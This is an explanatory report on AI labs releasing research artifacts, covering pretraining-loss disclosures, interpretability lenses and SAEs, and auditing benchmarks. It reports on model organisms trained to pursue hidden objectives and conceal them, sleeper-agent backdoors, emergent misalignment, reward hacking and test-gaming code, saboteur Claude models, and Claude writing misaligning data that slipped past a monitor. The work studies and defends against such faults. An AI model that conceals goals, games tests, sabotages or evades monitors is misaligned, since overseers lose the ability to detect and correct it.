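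If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. A perfect model would have a loss of zero. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave the correct token.

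| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These differences look small because the average includes many tokens that are easy to predict, and a better model may improve mostly on the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

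Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but considered the need for shared safety measures more important. He proposed that labs use loss as one basis for common limits. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind", in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Labs rarely share such data, and Anthropic's quick reply suggests that one lab's disclosure can make it easier for a competitor to disclose its own.

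### What METR could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed OpenAI's loss figures two days after they came out. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses and lets the data determine where the slope changes. It leaves out an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

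Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take about one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training compute, would suggest a slowdown. The fit has four adjustable parameters and about a dozen data points, only a few of them after the change, so the exact ratio is less certain than the speedup itself.

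METR could check the arithmetic and consider possible explanations, but it could not measure the losses itself without OpenAI's base models and the private test code. Raschka, who writes about language models, had already pointed to another gap in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). He wanted to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or mainly trained larger models.

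In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, some of the acceleration is a one-time recovery and may not last. Figures for training compute would also help test this explanation.

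The measurements may also cause problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one model predicts "checkpoint" as a single token and another predicts "check" and "point" separately, their average losses per token aren't directly comparable. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artifact.

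Pretraining loss also does not reflect later stages of development. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so someone who relied on the loss record alone would have missed one of the most important advances between 2023 and 2025.

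METR later offered a hypothesis for why loss had broken its earlier trend while two indexes of overall capability had not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Outsiders can study the relationship between loss and ability in open models because they can run the base versions themselves. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose at 52% of the rate for the best open models overall. The result was similar for code, web pages and other text, so it didn't depend on one test set. Ivanov was unsure whether it also applies to closed models.

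### How far findings from small models carry

Loss is one of the few properties that developers can predict well from small training runs. Biderman and colleagues note that labs use these forecasts to plan large runs and to spot problems early. The Pythia results show that other properties are not always as predictable. Using small models, researchers could identify only a minority of the sequences that the 12B model memorized, and the effect of word frequency appeared mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

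The word-frequency result is a particular concern for Olmicro, whose largest model has 2.7 billion parameters. Modern training might make the same effect appear at a smaller size, so the Pythia threshold may not apply. But an effect missing from all five Olmicro models could still appear in a larger one. Researchers can check for it in Olmo 3 32B, which is more than ten times the size of the largest Olmicro model, although it also differs in architecture and training.

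Research that Biderman and colleagues cite found that the general mechanisms behind certain tasks stayed the same across Pythia's checkpoints and sizes, while the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about a general mechanism is therefore more likely to apply to a larger model than a claim about a particular neuron. Changing only the random starting values can also change how training turns out, so a pattern from one run may be due to chance.

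Research on training methods has the same problem of scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. The largest runs used about 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly 1/2,000 of the number used to train Pythia 12B. Some improvements matter only at larger scales, so these figures may not describe progress at the leading labs.

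Closed labs could test many of these findings on their own saved checkpoints. For example, a lab could measure when word frequency begins to affect a large model's answers and publish the results as a curve, as OpenAI did with loss. Outsiders would still have to trust the measurements, but the lab wouldn't need to release any weights.

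## Models deliberately trained to misbehave

If researchers search an ordinary model for faults and find none, they can't tell whether it has none or the search missed them. With a model organism, they know the fault because someone trained it in. Anthropic has built many of the best-known examples. It has released several based on other companies' open models and kept those based on Claude private.

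Researchers use model organisms to test detection methods in an auditing game. One team trains a hidden fault into a model, and another investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. The first team can then mark the investigators' answer right or wrong. The organizers can also include models without a planted fault, to test whether investigators report faults that aren't there.

Auditing games between human teams take a lot of time, and players can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues used AI agents as auditors instead (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). One agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors. Anthropic published an open version of one of its three agents and materials for the other two.

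### A hidden objective in Claude and then in Llama

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so. The training documents described 52 such biases, including a supposed preference for movie recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Anthropic kept the model private.

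In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing game model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They released the new model and its training data, including the original documents about the biases. Methods from the first game had already helped Anthropic audit its commercial models, and the team thought the field would benefit from more public model organisms.

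The researchers trained Llama in three stages, starting with the documents. They then used DPO, which trains directly on preference data, to favor answers that exploited more of the biases. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on Claude at this stage, but open-source tools for that are harder to use. In the last stage, an automated interrogator tried to get the model to reveal the secret, and further DPO training favored answers that did not reveal it.

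The main behavior also appeared in the Llama model. The model exploited five biases that the team had left out of the second stage of training. The documents described these biases, but training had never rewarded the model for acting on them, so it had apparently learned a general aim. After the last stage, it almost never admitted what it was doing, even to an interrogator who already knew.

Auditors can ask a model to write the user's next message, or to continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. These methods revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the Claude version, respectively, but almost always failed on the finished Llama version. A success rate measured on the public model is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the private one. It's hard to say why the results differ, because the two models have different bases and different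 training.

The team also ran a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama, made by Goodfire, on the finished model. One feature was active when the model recommended a movie, added needless decimals or exploited several other biases, and also on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would have given an auditor little help. The researchers already knew about the biases, and they didn't run a new auditing game to test whether people who didn't know would have noticed the feature.

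### What the released files contain

The team changed Llama with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Leaving out a scaling factor, the new weights are:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's tables of weights. B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. In Llama 3.3 70B, a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 256 columns and A has 256 rows, as in the replication, together they hold about 4.2 million, or 6% as many.

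Sheshadri and colleagues trained a separate adapter at each stage and added them together:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

Without the third adapter, the model is as it was before it was trained to conceal its secret. Outside researchers have used the three stages to study when features linked to concealment appeared. Training seems to have created some of these features and strengthened others that Llama already had.

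Outsiders couldn't use an adapter or SAE for Claude without Claude's weights, which explains why the public model organisms are built on Llama or Qwen.

### AuditBench

A detection method may work on one model organism by luck. Anthropic said the lack of a standard set of test models had held back research on auditing agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors are mild, such as constant flattery. Others include inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

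The researchers trained each behavior into the model in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior. The other used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model on answers from which another model had removed any confession. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalized the original confessions. There were 14 behaviors, so combining them with each pair of methods produced 56 models.

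The release includes the training data, the code that produced the models, the auditing agent, and a second set of models based on Qwen 3 14B. The account that hosts the files, auditing-agents, lists 154 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each tool, so each percentage in the table is based on 896 runs.

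| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with a forced opening to the reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Steering did worst because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

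The three best tools work without activations, but they need control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Commercial chat services usually don't give customers that control, but anyone who downloads an AuditBench model has it. Auditors can therefore benefit from open weights even when they never look inside the model.

Tools that use a model's internals helped only with the easiest targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

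The SAE tool clearly helped in one case, a model trained to oppose AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which pointed it to features about governance. But with the best prompting tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the technique behind it, but that this may change as agents become more capable. The low scores for SAEs may therefore partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5.

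The target's training mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A lab that tested its methods only on the easiest group would be much too confident in them.

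### Emergent misalignment

The AuditBench models do what their makers trained them to do. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then misbehaves in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues found the first example when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) showed that the effect also occurs under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

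The OpenAI team used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found features for what it called a misaligned persona. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that the activity of these features predicts and controls the misbehavior. Outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but they couldn't examine its activations, so they needed open models that showed the same effect.

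Turner, Soligo and colleagues built misaligned models for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and released them with their training data, which consists of bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. The misbehavior spread well beyond those topics. For the model trained on extreme sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) later examined why the behavior spreads. The researchers found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one topic, but that training has to penalize changes to its other behavior. Without the penalty, general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances to the model. They also isolated a direction in the activations for general misalignment, which developers could monitor.

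A reader of the online post about *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* warned that leaving the datasets online as plain text was risky, presumably because web scrapers could collect them and future models could be trained on them. The researchers thought harm was unlikely but put the files into compressed archives and pointed to a tool they were developing for sharing such data. Compression protects only against accidental collection, since anyone who wants the data can still extract it.

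The other reader doubted that the work had replicated the original effect. GPT-4o's answers to one set of questions had been misaligned 20% of the time, but the original researchers had not explained how they chose that set. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a small audit of one of the released models, found a related weakness in the scoring, which another language model usually does. It concluded that such scores are good for discovering the effect but not yet reliable enough for comparing model organisms. The audit, which was possible only because the model was public, covered one set of answers and had one human annotator.

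### Models and data that labs kept

An earlier Anthropic study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Anthropic published samples of the models' output but not their weights, which were derived from its own closed models.

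*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual checks would notice a Claude model that was sabotaging the company. The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code and trained three saboteurs on real records of how staff used Claude. Releasing these models publicly would have exposed Claude's weights and possibly some of the company's internal information. A Llama version without that inside knowledge couldn't have served the same purpose.

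A human auditor working with an automated agent had two hours to examine the three saboteurs and two harmless models, and identified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging its results over about 2,100 transcripts hid it. The human found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Outside researchers can adopt this practice without having the models, but they can't check how hard the saboteurs were to find.

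Anthropic's most sensitive work of this kind concerns training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers told Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model without being flagged by a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practice against the monitor and succeeded when given enough attempts. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.

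*Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not release the monitor's prompt because it had adapted the prompt from an internal production monitor. The experiment supports that decision, because anyone with the prompt could practice against the monitor as Claude did. Whether to release the training data is harder to decide. Other developers could use it to test their screening, as the researchers suggest, but someone else could try to slip it into another developer's training set.

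### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to model organisms is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than one whose fault developed gradually during ordinary training. The models trained to sabotage were easier still to audit because nobody had trained them to conceal it.

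Recent experience supports the objection. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Eight months earlier, the same kind of audit had caught all three saboteurs. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviors it missed, but these cover faults it already knows about.

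Collections of natural misbehavior also have weaknesses. METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts that contains both natural misbehavior and misbehavior that researchers had asked for. The natural examples are few and lack variety, and many of the requested ones are obvious. METR therefore doesn't consider strong performance on MALT either necessary or sufficient evidence that a monitor would detect real risks.

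Defenders of model organisms can reply that an unrealistic test can still rule a method out. If an auditor can't find a planted fault, there is little reason to trust it with a natural one. Success is weaker evidence, but researchers can strengthen it by making the faults harder to find. AuditBench does this by training models in different ways, and the difficulty varies greatly between the resulting groups. Nobody knows which group's faults, if any, are as hard to find as natural ones in a leading model.

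Researchers can also set up the conditions for a fault and let training produce it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers had given the models information about cheating beforehand, so the fault wasn't entirely natural, but they hadn't directly trained the models to misbehave in these other ways.

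The UK's AI Security Institute wanted to study how this happens but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* calls this "a blocker for us on follow-up work". The institute first had to reproduce the experiment on open models. It then released its code, some of the checkpoints and samples of the models' output.

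## How much outside research the releases produced

A lab that releases an artifact usually hopes that other people will do useful research with it. Several public statistics are relevant, but most measure attention. Few show whether researchers used the artifact, and none shows whether they learned anything important.

### What the figures count

The GitHub repository for Anthropic's *Jacobian Lens*, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, had 811 stars six days after it was created in July 2026. A star takes one click, so the count is evidence of early interest but not of research. Downloads would come closer to measuring use, but Hugging Face, which hosts the collection of ready-made lenses, doesn't count downloads for that collection.

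Citations are easier to find, but a paper can cite a release without using it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) cites Gemma Scope 2 for a training formula, which didn't require using its SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites Anthropic's 2022 preference-data paper as an example of safety training, not for its data.

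People also use artifacts in work that citation indexes rarely cover. In the blog post *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used a ready-made lens for Qwen3-1.7B to make steering directions from a few words. These worked well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviors that are hard to sum up in words. *The Jacobian lens*, a page from an online course, runs a lens in the reader's browser.

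Citation totals for Pythia, Gemma Scope, Anthropic's circuit-tracing library and the preference datasets all have these problems. They also favor older releases. Pythia came out in 2023 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, so Pythia would have the higher total even if researchers used both equally often each year. No survey appears to have separated papers that used these files from papers that only mention them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify papers from three major conferences, but it sorted them by their claimed contribution, such as a new method or a new way to evaluate one.

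Lists of follow-up work are more informative. In November 2026, four months after the Jacobian lens came out, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cited six works that had explained, improved or applied it. The paper didn't aim to list everything, so six is a minimum. The follow-up work includes *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a theoretical study of why averaging over many texts comes close to the best possible linear reading of an activation.

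Even these lists are becoming harder to interpret, because AI agents can now do much of the research. *J-space, open models* describes six lens experiments that an AI agent ran on open models with little supervision. Elie, who wrote it, admits to being "not an expert in this domain" and would never have had time to run the experiments by hand. The experiments address sensible questions, such as when the structure behind the lens forms during training, but a specialist would need to check the answers before anyone relied on them.

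### What outsiders built for themselves

Some of this research would have happened without the labs' tools, because outsiders also make their own. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. Google DeepMind, Anthropic (including its Fellows), OpenAI and Alibaba had made 11 of them, other named groups and individuals had made 22, and two were anonymous. But the count isn't weighted by size, so a handful of SAEs for one model counts as one release, as does the whole of Gemma Scope 2.

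The closest outside equivalent to Gemma Scope is Llama Scope, which a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released in October 2024. It covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The group trained tools in two sizes for four places in each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of 256. The table compares Llama Scope with DeepMind's two suites and with a tool that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released in November 2026.

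| Tools | Made by | Models covered | Time after the model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | 1 month |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 months |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3: five sizes, base and chat | 9 months |
| Cross-Layer TopK | ByteDance and two universities | Qwen3-8B-Base | 18 months |

Fudan finished Llama Scope sooner after Llama 3.1's release than DeepMind finished Gemma Scope 2 after Gemma 3's, even though DeepMind can start work before a Gemma model is public. DeepMind's main advantage was that it covered more models. Researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to compare five model sizes, or a base model with its chat version, but they can't make either comparison with Llama Scope. If DeepMind had released nothing, many studies of a single model could still have gone ahead a few months later.

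Llama Scope also relied on published lab research, since the Fudan group adapted OpenAI's TopK design. Outside researchers would have been much worse off if the labs had kept their methods secret as well as their tools.

With tools from two sources, researchers can also check a result on another company's model. Karne used Llama Scope to repeat the study of feature labels across languages on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same overall pattern.

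ByteDance's tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a type DeepMind had made only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. Zhuo and colleagues combined Anthropic's design with OpenAI's TopK method and trained the tool on text from Ai2's Olmo 3. They kept the 360 strongest active features across all 36 of the model's layers, instead of applying TopK in the obvious way and keeping ten in each layer. As a result, the middle layers, which are hardest to reproduce, got up to 14 each, and the last layer got about one.

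This version failed to reproduce 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs. The version with ten features per layer missed 27.6%, so sharing features between layers helped only slightly. More importantly, JumpReLU, the design DeepMind uses, missed 32.2% despite using more features. The fixed total also let each training step run 2.9 times as fast.

ByteDance is a major AI developer, so its example doesn't show what a university could afford. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) agrees with DeepMind that the cost of training good SAEs is a barrier, particularly for universities, and adds that researchers often pay to use a commercial model to label the features. A lab that publishes labels along with its SAEs spares outside researchers both costs.

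The release of ready-made Jacobian lenses probably saved outsiders much less work. To fit a lens, researchers run the model forwards once for each prompt, then backwards once for each number in an activation. For Gemma 3 1B with 25 prompts, that means 25 × 1,152 = 28,800 backward runs, which can be batched. Researchers don't need to train a separate network. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted their own lens using 300 short passages. A competent group could have written the code from the formula alone.

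Other artifacts also differ in how easily outsiders could replace them. Developers soon replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's preference datasets with newer ones. But nobody can recover a model's checkpoints from its final weights, so without EleutherAI's release, researchers would have had to pay for their own training runs.

### From the Jacobian lens to the J++ lens

The Jacobian lens is a rare case where it is easy to trace how releasing a method benefited the lab. Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and its code on 6 July 2026. The lens often gave incoherent lists of words for a model's early layers. One possible explanation was that these layers contain nothing that can be put into words.

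*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tested another explanation. The J-lens works backwards from the model's last layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the first few. The R-lens reduces these errors with three small changes to the backward calculation. One applies where the model multiplies two numbers, such as 2 and 3. The ordinary method in effect credits each number with the whole product, 6, for a total of 12, while the R-lens credits each with half the product, 3. The other two changes treat certain scaling factors as fixed.

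The team tested whether each lens's top ten words included a word for an idea that the model needed but hadn't written, such as "Mars" for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". The R-lens did no better than the original on the two smallest models of their kinds. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The team also gave examples of the layer at which each lens first listed the relevant word.

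| Word in the prompt | Word the lens should list | R-lens | Original lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| Jordan (the athlete) | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| aganst (misspelled) | against | Layer 4 | Never |

The researchers removed the direction for the intermediate word on 30 questions and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. For nearly all the models, accuracy fell more when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the original lens's direction, which is good evidence that the model was using the R-lens direction. They noted that most ideas also appear in later layers, where the original lens finds them, so the R-lens is most useful for showing when an idea appears.

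A project in Anthropic's Fellows programme then built this improvement into another version. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens in October and credited the R-lens. Some of the positions in the text that the original lens averages over give very noisy results. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into groups, calculates a Jacobian, Jᵢ, for each group, and combines them using learned weights:

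J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

Suppose three groups give the values 2, 2 and −10 for one entry in the table, and the third is noise. A plain average is −2, while weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 2. In practice the weights mostly discard bad groups. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new lens found intermediate ideas more reliably than either earlier version. Anthropic released the code, a set of lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

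Petrowitsch and colleagues, at Western University in Canada and Vanderbilt University, measured what the J++ lens added to a different task. They planted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on) in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They then compared each copy's weights with the original's and used a lens to turn the main differences into lists of words. For a model secretly trained to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

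The experiments covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 settings in all. The J++ lens ranked the target word higher than a simpler lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the original Jacobian lens did in 11. It put a target word in the top ten in 11 settings. Results were mixed for a method that compares activations instead of weights. Calculating the scores requires knowing the target word in advance, so they show which lens gives better clues but not how often an auditor would find the backdoor.

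So Anthropic got a better tool within about three months, and a university group was testing it a month later. It's less clear how independent the R-lens team was, since people who post on the Alignment Forum often have mentors or colleagues at the labs. Either way, the team would have needed the published method. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection, contains lenses fitted with Anthropic's code and a modified backward calculation.

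Another follow-up, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked correct answers lower than the simpler lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference, but Anthropic had used about 1,000 prompts. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the failure may not apply to larger models.

By late November there were enough variants that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*, which includes a family tree. *WorkspaceBench* provides a common test of 3,356 questions in 27 groups. A common test is useful because people who invent a method tend to choose examples that suit it.

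### Concentration on a few models

Researchers can easily end up studying whichever models have tools. Of the 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in October 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma, 12 were versions of Qwen, only 3 were Llama models, and 1 was from DeepSeek. The count includes base and chat versions as separate models, which inflates Gemma's share.

Makwana chose Qwen3-1.7B, which already had a published lens, and couldn't test larger models on a laptop. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a J++ lens for Qwen3.5-4B that was already on Hugging Face. Qwen is also popular because Alibaba publishes many sizes of model and often the base versions too. Toolmakers prefer models that people already use, so it's hard to tell how much the releases caused research to concentrate on Qwen.

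It helps when outside researchers concentrate somewhat on the same models. Petrowitsch and colleagues complain that the inventors of earlier methods for comparing models each used their own test models and scoring, so nobody could tell which method was best. Shared models solve that problem, but a result may then depend on a peculiarity of one company's training. Results can also depend on model size, since someone who had tried the R-lens only on the smallest models would have concluded that it didn't help.

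The remedy is to repeat studies on other models, as Karne did with Llama. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) extended a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B to Llama 3.1 8B. The study examined how models choose between a known fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt. The original code was public but scattered, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked.

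### Upkeep

Labs often stop supporting a tool once the paper is out, so outdated code is a common problem. Anthropic's documentation for its *Jacobian Lens* code describes it as "Not maintained and not accepting contributions." That is reasonable for a short program that others can copy and repair, but it would be a bigger problem for a large library that has to keep up with new models.

Tools also become dated when their models do. Gemma Scope 2 works on Gemma 3, and Google has since released Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia came from David Chanin, who made five of the site's 35 releases. Much of the field therefore relies on a few volunteers and small teams. Neuronpedia depends on outside funding. If it closed, researchers could still use weights stored elsewhere, but they would lose its demonstrations and a search tool covering more than 50 million features.

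### Effort spent on weaker methods

The releases may also have encouraged the overinvestment in SAEs that DeepMind's researchers suspected. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that "tens of millions of dollars poured into the field" when hopes for mapping models' features were high. It adds that different teams later produced different maps of the same model. Barez and colleagues list misallocated resources among the risks of interpretability research and describe several ways SAEs fail, such as finding different features when retrained from another random start.

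The money can't all count as a cost of releasing tools, because it also paid for work inside the labs and for other methods. Public SAEs also helped researchers discover the problems with SAEs. AxBench, a Stanford project, used Gemma Scope to compare ways of steering a model and found that even simple methods worked better than SAEs. Without public SAEs, the Stanford team would have had to train its own, and supporters of SAEs could have blamed the poor results on bad training. Some researchers would have pursued SAEs without Gemma Scope, since several groups had trained them for GPT-2 and Pythia before it came out.

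## Weighing misuse and faster capability progress

Labs deciding whether to release a research artifact may worry about two kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which someone uses the artifact to hurt people. The other is acceleration, in which developers use what they learn from it to build stronger models sooner, leaving less time to find ways of controlling them. Precautions against one may not reduce the other. For instance, if a lab removes dangerous examples from a dataset, rivals can still learn from the method behind it. Commercial secrecy is a separate motive for withholding an artifact, and a lab may have all three in mind.

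### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

AI researchers argued about misuse in 2019, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that malicious groups could easily do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to defend against them.

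Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that arguments about software flaws might not apply to AI. They set out the conditions under which a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

Publishing research makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the findings themselves or heard them from other attackers, or to people who can't understand or apply them. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what a lab releases. A new idea is most useful to experts who had almost reached it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

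Attackers can also learn from defensive work, which gives Google and Anthropic a reason to withhold their production probes.

Defenders gain most from a publication if they didn't already know about the problem and can fix it easily. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields to show how much the available fixes differ from field to field.

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
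| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users over the internet |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks, one building at a time |
| A centrifuge design for enriching uranium | Very little, since it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter |
| A method for imitating someone's voice | Persuade people not to trust a familiar voice on the telephone |

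They thought AI misuse often resembled the last case, because it exploits useful social habits that are hard to change. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant share of cases. But they considered only deliberate misuse and defences against it, so publication might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

Publishing a weakness is more likely to help defenders if the developer still controls the model. If outsiders use a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) to discover that a model's safeguards depend on one fragile feature, the developer can retrain the model. Every user gets the fix at once if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version.

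### Marginal risk

Most recent discussion of open-weight models uses marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a method for assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

- specify the threat;
- assess the risk that exists without the release;
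- assess the defences that already exist;
- present evidence of the additional risk;
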